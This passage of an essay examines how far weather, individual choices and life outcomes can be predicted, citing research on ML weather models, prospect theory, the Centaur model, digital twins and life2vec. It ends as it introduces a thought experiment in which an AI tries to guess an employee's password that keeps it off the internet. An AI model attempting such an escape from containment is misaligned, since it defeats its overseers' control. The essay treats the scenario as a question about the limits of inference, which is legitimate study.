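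Forecasters fill the gap with their previous forecast, in a procedure called data assimilation. Suppose the last forecast predicted a current temperature of 12 °C at some place, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 14 °C, with a typical error of 0.5 degrees. The best estimate weights each value by one over the square of its typical error, so the thermometer counts four times as much as the forecast, and the estimate is 13.6 °C. Its typical error is 0.45 degrees, smaller than that of either source.

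ECMWF does this for the whole atmosphere at once with a method called 4D-Var. It searches for the starting state x that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

J(x) = ½(x − x_b)ᵀB⁻¹(x − x_b) + ½ Σₜ (yₜ − Hₜ(x))ᵀR⁻¹(yₜ − Hₜ(x))

The first term measures how far x is from the previous forecast x_b. The second measures how far the observations yₜ, made at various times t over several hours, differ from Hₜ(x), the readings the instruments would have given if the weather had developed from x. The matrices B and R describe the typical errors of the forecast and the observations.

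The laws of physics enter through Hₜ and greatly reduce the number of measurements needed. For example, if a satellite detects a patch of moist air moving east, only starting states with a suitable wind can reproduce that movement, so the computer can infer the wind without a direct measurement. The previous forecast serves as a prior that contains information from observations made days earlier and far away.

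Better use of existing measurements can also improve forecasts. Weather stations have long recorded the temperature two metres above the ground, and ECMWF began using these readings in 4D-Var in November 2024. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the upgrade that included this change reduced the number of large errors in surface temperature and wind by about 10 percent in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics.

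The model also needs fitted coefficients, because many weather processes are smaller than one of its cells. A cumulus cloud may be only a kilometre wide, and eddies in turbulent air can be as small as a millimetre. The IFS represents their average effect with formulas called parametrisations. The coefficients in these formulas set how quickly a rising cloud mixes with the drier air around it, how fast ice crystals fall, and how soon droplets merge into rain. Meteorologists get the coefficients from field measurements and detailed simulations of small regions, and adjust them to make forecasts more accurate.

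Most of these coefficients resemble the drag coefficient of a pendulum, since the equations of fluid flow determine the mixing in principle. But a model with millimetre cells would need about 5 × 10²⁷ cells to cover the lowest 10 kilometres of the atmosphere. Even a perfect calculation of the coefficients would leave some uncertainty, because one large cloud and many small ones can give a cell the same average humidity and still develop differently. To allow for this, ECMWF runs an ensemble, a set of about 50 forecasts that start from slightly different states, and varies the uncertain coefficients at random between them.

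### Lorenz and the two-week limit

In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reran part of a simulation of a very simple atmosphere. He typed in numbers from a printout that showed three decimal places, but the computer had stored six. The new run followed the old one at first, but by the second simulated month the two no longer resembled each other.

Lorenz argued in 1969 that more precise measurements cannot extend weather forecasts indefinitely, although the horizon formula implies that they could. His reason was that errors grow faster in smaller features. An error in the position of a thundercloud can ruin a forecast of that cloud within an hour, while an error in a large storm system takes days to matter. Small errors also spread to larger features.

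Let τ be the time that errors take to spread to the largest weather patterns from patterns half that size. In turbulence of the kind Lorenz assumed, each halving of size shortens the corresponding time to about 63 percent, or 2^(−2/3). An error that begins in extremely small features therefore reaches the largest ones after

T = τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = τ/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ

The sum is finite although it has infinitely many terms. If τ is about five days, the limit is about 13.5 days. Observing everything down to about 5 kilometres, a thousandth of the size of the largest patterns, would bring forecasters within a few hours of this limit.

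*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Lorenz's 1969 model leaves out friction and the process by which storms draw energy from the temperature difference between the tropics and the poles. He later accepted that this made it unsuitable for measuring the limit. Models that include these processes give somewhat longer limits. According to one such study from 2019, reducing starting errors to a tenth of their present size would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In simulations detailed enough to represent large clouds, errors stopped growing, meaning nothing predictable was left, after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

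### Forecasts learned from past weather

Since about 2022, neural networks have competed with physical models. Most of them learn from ERA5, a reanalysis that ECMWF made by applying a single modern assimilation system to decades of old observations. ERA5 gives a complete estimate of the global weather at regular intervals. GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. It then repeats this step, using its own predictions as input, to forecast further ahead. The version that Vonich and Hakim used has 36.7 million parameters and learned from about 54,000 states, spaced six hours apart, from 1979 to 2015.

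This network's training data, ERA5, uses a physical model to fill the gaps between observations, so it contains much of the content of the equations of motion, although nobody programmed them into the network. The network's fitted parameters replace both the equations and the parametrisations.

ECMWF put its own network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into daily use in February 2025, and added an ensemble version in July. Haiden and Chevallier report that its errors several days ahead are typically 5 to 15 percent smaller than those of the physical model. Its rainfall forecasts are about 10 percent better, equivalent to getting the same forecast half a day to a day earlier. It also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much more accurately, but underestimates their strength.

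DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones does better still. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) found it significantly more accurate than ECMWF's physical ensemble for 99.2 percent of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, at lead times of up to 15 days. On average, its five-day forecasts were as accurate as physical forecasts made 27 hours closer to the event. If errors double every two days, the physical model would need starting errors about a third smaller to gain those 27 hours.

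AIFS starts from the state that the physical system has estimated with 4D-Var, and WeatherNext Cyclones also starts from ECMWF's estimate, so the networks' advantage comes from a more accurate model rather than better knowledge of the starting state. Some of what a network learns is specific to the system that prepared its data. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that an upgrade to the physical system, meant to improve the starting states, raised the network's errors in surface temperature by up to 20 percent. ECMWF had to train the network further on the new starting states. Researchers have built networks that work directly from observations, but Alet and colleagues say that these do not yet match the best cyclone forecasts.

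### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Unlike a physical law, which applies to storms of any strength, a fitted network may work only for weather like that in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They retrained the network FourCastNet after removing from its training data every moment when sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed about a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another on data with a random quarter removed but no strong cyclones taken out.

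Each version then forecast 20 cyclones of Category 5, the highest, from 2018 to 2023. The two versions trained with strong cyclones predicted the fall in pressure fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The version trained without them predicted that pressures would barely fall below 980 hectopascals, but the real ones fell below 970. When it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. It forecast ordinary weather and the cyclones' paths as well as the other versions did, so the usual measures of accuracy would not have revealed this failure.

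The network could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific, the retrained networks still forecast many of the strongest storms in that region reasonably well. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics, which were in all the training data, did not help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones, probably because a different process drives them.

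Even the version trained on all the data had not fully learned the physics of a cyclone. Above the layer of air slowed by the surface, the pressure difference that pulls air towards the centre nearly balances the effects of the storm's rotation and the Earth's:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height at which the air has a certain pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the speed of the wind around the centre, and f is a number that depends on latitude. ERA5 satisfies this equation, but the network's forecasts did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre.

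Neural networks show the same weakness with other extremes. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected about 250,000 cases from 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at some place was more extreme than any value for that month from 1979 to 2017. With few exceptions, GraphCast and two other networks matched or beat ECMWF's physical model on ordinary weather, but the physical model predicted the records more accurately at nearly all lead times. The networks' errors grew roughly in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. However, Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

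All these networks give a single forecast and were trained to minimise the average squared error, which favours predictions close to the mean. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested newer networks that produce ensembles. One of them, DeepMind's FGN, predicted location more accurately than ECMWF's physical ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 cyclones they compared in 2025, but it still underestimated the strongest winds.

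Additional measurements seem to correct much of this. A cell in the usual training data is about 28 kilometres wide, too wide to show a cyclone's peak winds. Alet and colleagues therefore also trained WeatherNext Cyclones on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The database takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for the atmospheric data. The network then forecast wind strength more accurately than a specialised American physical model with much finer cells. Forecasters had generally thought that such accuracy required fine cells, so the coarse data contained more information about a storm's strength than they had realised. But Alet and colleagues did not remove strong storms from the training data, so their results don't show that the network can predict a storm stronger than any it has learned from.

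### Thirty days with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to question the two-week limit. They took a starting state from ERA5, ran a forecast, and compared it with the weather that followed. They then calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would alter the forecast's error, and adjusted the numbers slightly to reduce that error. They repeated this hundreds of times, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer ones. Most of the changes were no larger than the typical errors in estimates like ERA5.

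They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The error at ten days fell by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in every case. They extended the procedure to 32 days for 61 of these starting times. The resulting forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and were detectably better than chance for 33 days.

The procedure used the later weather to find the starting state, so these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. They show that GraphCast can follow the real weather for about a month from some starting states. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to identify such a state in time to make a forecast.

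Doing so would probably require extraordinary precision. Vonich and Hakim found that when two GraphCast forecasts start from nearly the same state, the difference between them doubles about once a day from the third day. An error that doubles daily from day 3 to day 30 grows by a factor of 2²⁷, or more than 100 million. The computer calculations also needed more precision for longer forecasts, though to a lesser degree. Numbers with about seven significant digits were precise enough to optimise forecasts of up to 14 days, but longer forecasts needed about 16 digits.

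It is less clear whether the result applies to the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim argued that errors in small features may hardly affect large weather patterns, in which case Lorenz's limit would be too short. But their version of GraphCast uses cells about 110 kilometres wide, so it leaves out the small features in which Lorenz's fast-growing errors begin. The changes to the starting state may also have compensated for errors in GraphCast itself. When they used the new starting states in another network, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast.

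In a second study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim examined this possibility by leaving the starting state unchanged and adjusting GraphCast's parameters instead, separately for each of 36 forecasts. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 percent, compared with 79 percent for adjusting the starting state and 80 percent for adjusting both. One therefore cannot tell from good agreement with the later weather whether the starting state or the model was wrong. Adjusting the parameters separately for each day reduced the error by 87 percent, but with a greater risk of fitting only that particular stretch of weather.

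In another experiment, Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast as well as GraphCast's. The new starting states improved GraphCast's forecasts by 31 percent instead of 79, and Pangu-Weather's by 21 percent instead of 14. Much of the original improvement evidently came from compensating for GraphCast's own errors. Vonich and Hakim now write that they are less certain that the 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit.

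### Whether chaos limits any intelligence

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one moment. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to it, and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. This is the few-constants view with the added assumption that the starting state is already known.

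In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, use chaos to answer Laplace. Every instrument has limited precision, every calculation has rounding errors, outside forces disturb every system, and quantum mechanics adds more uncertainty. In a chaotic system, these small uncertainties grow until they ruin the prediction, and reducing them extends how far ahead one can predict only logarithmically. They conclude that proving a system is chaotic also proves that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns there. They also apply the argument to the human brain, and so to how well anyone could predict or manipulate a person.

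This argument is strong for forecasts of a particular course of events. If the studies of the two-week limit are roughly right, the best possible forecaster with nearly perfect instruments could predict the weather in the middle latitudes perhaps a week further ahead than people can now. Better reasoning alone would gain less than that, but it can still help, since WeatherNext Cyclones gained about a day from the same starting states.

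One reply is that the same argument would imply that no intelligent being can plan very far, because planning requires prediction and nobody can predict chaotic systems, which are common, for long. Yet humans live among these systems and have traveled to the Moon. Chaos therefore does not show how much predictable structure a better reasoner could still find. Heninger and Johnson could fairly answer that they claimed only that some abilities of intelligence have a ceiling, not that intelligence is useless. The remaining disagreement is about how many important tasks depend on forecasts near that ceiling, which has to be settled case by case.

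Many plans need only statistics, which can remain predictable after the details no longer are. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next June, but an engineer can use rainfall records to design a drain. Heninger and Johnson accept this for simple chaotic systems, but add that in some other systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

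People can also choose plans that work whatever happens. A roof is useful in any weather, so its builder does not need a forecast. Critics of the essay pointed out that a superintelligence asked to solve a problem would look for such plans instead of ones that depend on predicting unpredictable events.

An agent that can act can also steer. A good pinball player watches the ball and uses the flippers to keep it where it is easy to control, rather than predicting 20 collisions ahead. Each collision multiplies the error by 5, so the player needs log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of new information per collision to keep the error from growing, which is easy to get by looking. Steering replaces one impossibly precise measurement at the start with regular rough ones, but the agent soon loses control if those measurements stop.

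The sensitivity that makes a chaotic system hard to predict also means small pushes can have large effects. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting state of a weather model's forecast of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered forecast, the storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US east coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. They obtained similar results for four other hurricanes.

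This worked in a computer, where Hakim and Agrawal knew the starting state exactly and could try as many changes as they liked. Someone steering a real hurricane with small pushes would have to know its state and behaviour well enough to predict what each push would do, so they would face the same limit as a forecaster on how far ahead they could predict. Frequent corrections could overcome this limit, as they do in pinball, but other people's corrections could cancel them.

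### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram described a different limit, which applies even when someone knows the starting state and the law exactly. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to work through every step.

His best-known example is Rule 30, a rule that updates a row of black and white cells step by step. If a cell and its right neighbour were both white, the cell takes its left neighbour's previous colour. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour. Starting from one black cell, the rule produces a pattern whose middle column looks random. Nothing has to be measured, and the rule fits into eight bits, but following it to find the middle cell's colour after a billion steps takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ cell updates.

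Rule 90 is as simple as Rule 30, but it has a shortcut. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. The pattern matches the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, and a theorem gives the colour of any cell from the binary digits of its position. For the billionth step, this means checking about 30 digits. Wolfram conjectures that most processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple resemble Rule 30. This is hard to prove because an undiscovered shortcut may exist. In 2019 he offered a prize for determining how much computation it takes to find the colour of a cell in Rule 30's middle column.

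Faster computers extend predictions of an irreducible process much more than more precise measurements extend predictions of a chaotic one. The work for Rule 30 grows as the square of the number of steps, so a computer 10,000 times as fast can compute 100 times as many steps in the same time, whereas measuring a pinball 10,000 times more precisely extends the prediction by fewer than six collisions. Predicting an irreducible process also requires no new data, only time. The same is true of analyzing a chess position or calculating the energies of a crystal from quantum mechanics.

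An irreducible process can also be easier to predict in less detail. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that some seemingly irreducible systems of cells follow simpler, predictable rules when the cells are grouped into blocks, much as physicists group the atoms of a magnet.

The atmosphere may well be irreducible at the level of individual molecules, but forecasters only want averages over cells several kilometres wide. The physical model needs a supercomputer to calculate these averages. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, the learned model takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor. Much of the physical calculation was therefore avoidable, although nobody could have known this before researchers trained neural networks on decades of recorded weather.

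## Individual people, their choices and their lives

Weather-forecasting networks learned from records that a physical model had helped to complete. Nobody has found comparable equations of motion for human behaviour, but psychologists do have a formula with only a few parameters for one narrow part of it, choices between gambles.

### A formula for gambles

Suppose someone offers a coin toss that pays $150 for heads and costs $100 for tails. A player gains $25 on average, yet many people refuse. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained such choices with prospect theory, which they published in 1979 and revised in 1992. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss compared with what they have now. They care less about each additional dollar, and they dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size. The value of gaining or losing x dollars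 is

v(gain of x) = x^α

v(loss of x) = −λx^β

People also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A gain with probability p has the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and the weight of a loss has the same form, with another parameter, δ, in place of γ. For a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss, each value is multiplied by its weight, and the person accepts if the sum is above zero.

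Tversky and Kahneman estimated the five parameters from the answers of 25 graduate students. The median values were α = β = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69. With these values, winning $150 is worth 150^0.88 = 82.2, and losing $100 is worth −2.25 × 100^0.88 = −129.5. A probability of one half has a weight of 0.421 for the gain and 0.454 for the loss. The coin toss is therefore worth

0.421 × 82.2 − 0.454 × 129.5 = −24.2

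and the formula correctly predicts a refusal. The same five numbers explain why people buy lottery tickets. A 1 percent chance has a weight of 5.5 percent, so a 1 percent chance of winning $100 is worth about as much as $3.70 in cash.

The formula predicts exact amounts less well. It implies that a typical student would accept the toss only if the prize for heads were at least about $274. When Tversky and Kahneman asked the students what prize they would need, the median answer was about $200. One possible reason for the gap is that the formula combines the median of each parameter, and that combination may not describe any actual student.

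People also don't always choose the same way twice. To predict how often someone accepts a gamble worth V, modellers usually add a sixth parameter, φ, for how consistently the person chooses:

P(accept) = 1/(1 + e^(−φV))

All six are fitted coefficients, and no theory of the brain predicts their values, but they are fairly stable. In 2024 Alexander Brown and others reviewed 607 published estimates of λ from many groups of people and found an average near 2. Someone who knows that average can make a useful prediction about a new group's choices without testing anybody, which is about as close as psychology comes to the few-constants view.

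### Larger models of choice

In 2021 Joshua Peterson, Thomas Griffiths and others collected people's answers to about 10,000 choices between two gambles, far more than in any earlier experiment. They trained neural networks to predict what share of people would pick each gamble. The first networks had to obey the assumptions of classical theories, and the researchers then relaxed those assumptions step by step.

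When a network could learn any value curve and any weighting curve, it learned curves much like those of prospect theory. More flexible networks predicted better, but only with a lot of data. Predictions improved most when the networks no longer assumed that people value a gamble without regard to the alternative. Peterson and his colleagues then built a simpler, nearly as accurate model with two value curves and two weighting curves, in which a small network sets the mix for each pair of gambles. Prospect theory had therefore captured much of the pattern with five parameters, and data from thousands more problems revealed a moderate amount that it had missed.

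Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, extended this approach to many other kinds of choice. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments, including gambles, memory tests and games with slot machines, into ordinary language. The experiments included 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 further on data from 90 percent of the participants and called the result Centaur. The training left Llama's 70 billion parameters unchanged and added about 100 million new ones.

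If a model gives a probability p to the choice a person actually made, its error on that choice is −ln p. On the remaining participants, Centaur's average error was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised psychological models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur therefore typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with about 57 percent for the specialised models. Centaur was better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

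Centaur also did well on some experiments that were not in its training data. One was a familiar game retold with magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another had three slot machines, while the most similar training experiment had two. In the game with three machines, Centaur's error was 0.42 and the specialised model's was 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 from guessing at random among three options. The specialised model was at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues had fitted its coefficients to the game with two machines.

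Much of Centaur's lead seems to come from being given the same person's earlier choices in the session. Binz and colleagues checked this with the gambles collected by Peterson's group. They estimated a noise ceiling, the best score a model could reach if each choice depended only on the gamble and on chance. Centaur exceeded the ceiling when it was given a participant's previous choices, because those choices contain patterns that the ceiling does not account for. When it had to predict each choice separately, Centaur, with its 70 billion parameters, only matched older models that have a handful, and all of them reached about half of the ceiling.

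### What Centaur has learned

Critics of Centaur have found other signs that it relies more on the sequence of choices than on the task. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks and left only the record of what each participant saw and did. Centaur still predicted the choices better than the specialised models on all four. It also did so when the instructions were replaced with an order to always answer "J", which a model that followed instructions would have obeyed. On two of the tasks, it still outperformed the specialised models when given only the keys a participant had pressed.

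Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate answers. Centaur was still most accurate with the correct instructions, so it does make some use of them. A person's habits are legitimate evidence for someone who only wants predictions, but they come from measurements of that person made a few minutes earlier.

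Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that predicting the next choice is easier than producing realistic behaviour. Suppose a person picks one of two slot machines 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and switches to the second machine for the next 45 picks. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right 98 times out of 99, but if it plays the game itself, it never switches machines.

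Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play a game with two machines, in which the better machine became the worse one halfway through. Centaur switched machines less clearly than Llama without the extra training, and in some runs it never adapted. In a second game, people explore more when they know they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. On a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data, a specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting and imitating people's choices.

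Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite for the second game, finding that Centaur, playing by itself, earned about as many points as people (54.1 on average, compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Both results can be correct, because Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed with the number of turns left, and different behaviour can produce similar totals. Errors in a density functional can likewise cancel in the calculated energy.

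Others object to Centaur's aim. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it could model almost any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not a human produced them. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that nothing in the model's design reflects basic limits of the human mind, and that it behaves implausibly under absurd instructions. These objections matter a great deal for explaining the mind, but for forecasting they matter mainly because a model without such limits may fail in situations unlike those in its training data.

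Centaur's developers have since published evidence on this last point in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), for which they assembled a larger collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Centaur consistently predicted responses better than the original model on tasks it had not seen in training, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This suggests that Centaur learned something that carries over to new tasks. But the comparison concerns predictions of people's responses, so it does not address the criticism about behaviour that Centaur produces by itself.

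A large model can also help researchers find a small one. In the 2025 study, Binz and colleagues examined an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of different reliability. They asked a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to propose an explanation of the choices, then looked at the cases that Centaur predicted well and the explanation did not. These cases led them to a formula that mixes two habits, counting the good ratings and trusting the most reliable expert. The formula described the choices in this experiment about as well as Centaur did, with only two fitted coefficients for each person, one for the mixture and one for noise.

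### Predicting the average

Peterson's networks predicted how many people would pick a gamble, which is much easier than predicting what one person will pick. A person's answer to a question combines the average answer, the person's lasting difference from that average, and passing influences such as mood. In a survey of 1,000 people, the differences and passing influences largely cancel, leaving an error in the average of about σ/√1000, or 3 percent of σ, the typical spread between people.

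In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and two colleagues tested whether GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, could predict such averages. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants. In a typical experiment of this kind, some participants read a message, others do not, and the researchers measure how much the message changes the average answer. They described the experiments to GPT-4 and asked how people with various backgrounds would respond. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.85, and people who tried to forecast the results did no better.

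Hewitt and his colleagues looked separately at studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation for these was 0.90, so memorised results cannot explain GPT-4's success.

The high correlation shows that the model ranked the effects well, but it does not measure whether the model got their sizes right, and the predicted effects were too large on average. Another limit is that survey experiments measure what people say immediately after reading something. The result is still strong evidence that existing text contains a great deal of information about how the average American reacts to a message. A researcher with 20 candidate messages could use the model to discard the least promising ones without surveying anyone. These predictions need no new data because the text already records what millions of people have said and done, but they are reliable only while people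 continue to react in similar ways.

### Digital twins

In this field, a digital twin is a language model given information about one real person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. Companies have begun selling twins as substitutes for survey participants, and one start-up has raised $100 million.

In the first large test, researchers interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model to create a twin of each person. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the twins reached a normalised accuracy of 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, compared with 0.74 for a model that knew only each person's demographic details. Normalised accuracy is the share of people's answers that the twins match, divided by the share that people repeat when asked again later. If people repeat 80 percent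 of their answers and the twins match 68 percent, the normalised accuracy is 0.85. In economic games, where participants decide how to divide or invest money, the twins reached only 0.66.

The data from that test are not public, so other researchers could not easily check how much the interviews had already covered the survey's questions. To create a public dataset, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences, which took each person almost two and a half hours on average. Twins built from these answers were 72 percent accurate on questions the researchers had held back, by a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. That is 88 percent of the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers when asked the same questions again.

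Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from politics and privacy to luxury goods. They compared each person with his or her twin on 164 outcomes that they had specified in advance. To measure accuracy, they divided the average difference between the two answers by the length of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. A twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 has an accuracy of 0.833. They measured the same things for models with less information:

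| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, ordinary model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All answers to about 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model reached an accuracy of 0.734 without any personal information, because most people give fairly similar answers to most questions. The 14 demographic facts raised this a little. The hundreds of other answers added only 0.002, which could easily be chance.

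The correlations are more informative because they measure whether a twin's answer tends to be high when that person's answer is high compared with other people's. The additional answers clearly improved the correlations. But a correlation of 0.197 corresponds to an R² of only about 0.04, even after correcting the twins' answers for a wrong average or spread.

The earlier interview study reported much higher correlations because its researchers calculated them across questions instead of across people. If people rate how much they value their family and how much they enjoy paying taxes, nearly everyone will rate family higher. A twin that gives the same two answers for everybody will therefore agree well with each person across the questions, even though it contains no information about any of them. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same problem with personality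 questionnaires. Models with low average errors mostly stayed close to what they would have predicted for people in general, and only a few combinations of model and trait, mainly with GPT-4, showed clearer signs of matching the individual.

The twins were not especially good at predicting averages either. Their average answer differed from the average person's by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error expected from a survey of ten people. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers reflected stereotypes and were more rational than people's.

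Some of these faults may come from the models rather than from a lack of information about the people. Companies train language models to be helpful and correct, and Binz and colleagues (2026) found that this training makes nearly every model worse at predicting human responses. Models that have not yet had this training have continued to improve. Twins built from such a model, or trained on individual differences instead of only being given a description of the person in the prompt, might do better than those of Peng and colleagues.

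The same study suggests that a better starting model is not enough. Binz and colleagues gave various models facts about the participants in their experiments, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results. The improvement in predicting an individual's responses ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, practically nothing, and models that had not yet been trained as assistants did not benefit noticeably more. A person's earlier choices in the same game, by contrast, had greatly improved Centaur's predictions. The most useful data about someone seem to be recent observations of nearly the same behaviour, but relying on them saves the fewest measurements.

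### Six outcomes at age 15

In a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge, Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and many other researchers tested how well anyone can predict events that matter more than answers to a survey. The contest, whose results they published in 2020, used a study of 4,242 American families with a child born around 2000. Interviewers had visited the families at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9, and had recorded nearly 13,000 variables for each family.

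The contestants had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, whether the family had been evicted, whether it lacked basic necessities, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken part in job training. They received the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers tested the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld. Many of the 160 teams that submitted predictions used modern machine learning.

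The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error is √0.8, or 89 percent, of the error from predicting the average for every child. For an R² of 0.05, it is 97 percent. The best submissions were only slightly better than the organisers' very simple model, which used three predictors about the mother at the time of the birth and a related measurement from age 9.

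Here, too, a few numbers contain most of the predictive information that researchers could extract from thousands. But this is weak support for the few-constants view, because predictions about the families remained poor even with all the variables, while those about magnets and cells were good even though most parameters hardly mattered.

The teams' predictions for a given family were much closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. Different methods failed on the same children, which suggests that the data limited accuracy more than the choice of method did. This is not proof, because all the teams learned from the same 2,121 families and might have missed the same patterns.

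Lundberg and several colleagues investigated the failures in a study published in 2024. They interviewed 40 of the families at length, including some whose children had turned out very differently from the predictions, and combined what they heard with a mathematical division of the error. Let Y be the outcome, X everything recorded about the family, and f(X) the prediction. The average squared error is then

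E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(E[Y|X] − f(X))²]

The first term on the right measures how much outcomes differ between families with identical records. No method can reduce it without more information about each family. The second term measures how far the prediction is from the best one the records allow, and it shrinks with a better method or more families to learn from.

The first term has several sources. The survey at age 9 omitted some important facts, such as a neighbour who helped with homework, and covered others only roughly, for instance with a single question about how close the child was to their father. Other events had not happened yet. If a parent died in an accident when the child was 12, no questionnaire at age 9 could have recorded it. A more capable reasoner could reduce the second term and might think of better questions, but it could not infer the accident from the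 earlier answers.

Nobody knows how the unexplained 80 percent or more divides between the two terms. The second could be substantial, because data with almost 13,000 variables and only 2,121 families to learn from contain many chance patterns. One way to find out is to use data on far more people.

In a study published in late 2023, Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and others trained a transformer called life2vec on Danish population registers, which record the jobs, incomes, addresses and diagnoses of about six million people almost day by day. The network treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. One of its tasks was to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. On a sample in which half had died, it was right about 78 percent of the time and did better than simpler methods, including the mortality tables that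 insurers use.

That is better than any result in the Fragile Families Challenge, but death is a different kind of outcome because it often follows a serious diagnosis, which is in the records. The figure also looks less impressive in an ordinary population. Suppose that 1.5 percent of people of this age die within four years, and that the network is right 78 percent of the time both for those who die and for those who survive. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 117 of the 150 who die and about 2,170 who survive. Only about 5 percent of the people it flagged would die. An insurer can use a prediction that identifies a group with three times the average risk, but it is of little use for predicting what will happen to one member of that group.

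The registers still lack most of what happens in a life, including friendships, quarrels and plans. Phones and private messages might contain enough to predict individual lives much better. So far, better methods and data on more people have improved predictions to a limited degree, and nobody has yet measured how much is left to chance.

### The name of a first cat

To show that reasoning reveals little about some personal facts, titotal imagines an AI that has to guess a password on its first attempt. An employee of an AI company chose the password, which has up to ten characters and keeps the AI off the internet. The AI's only evidence is a week of chat with that employee.

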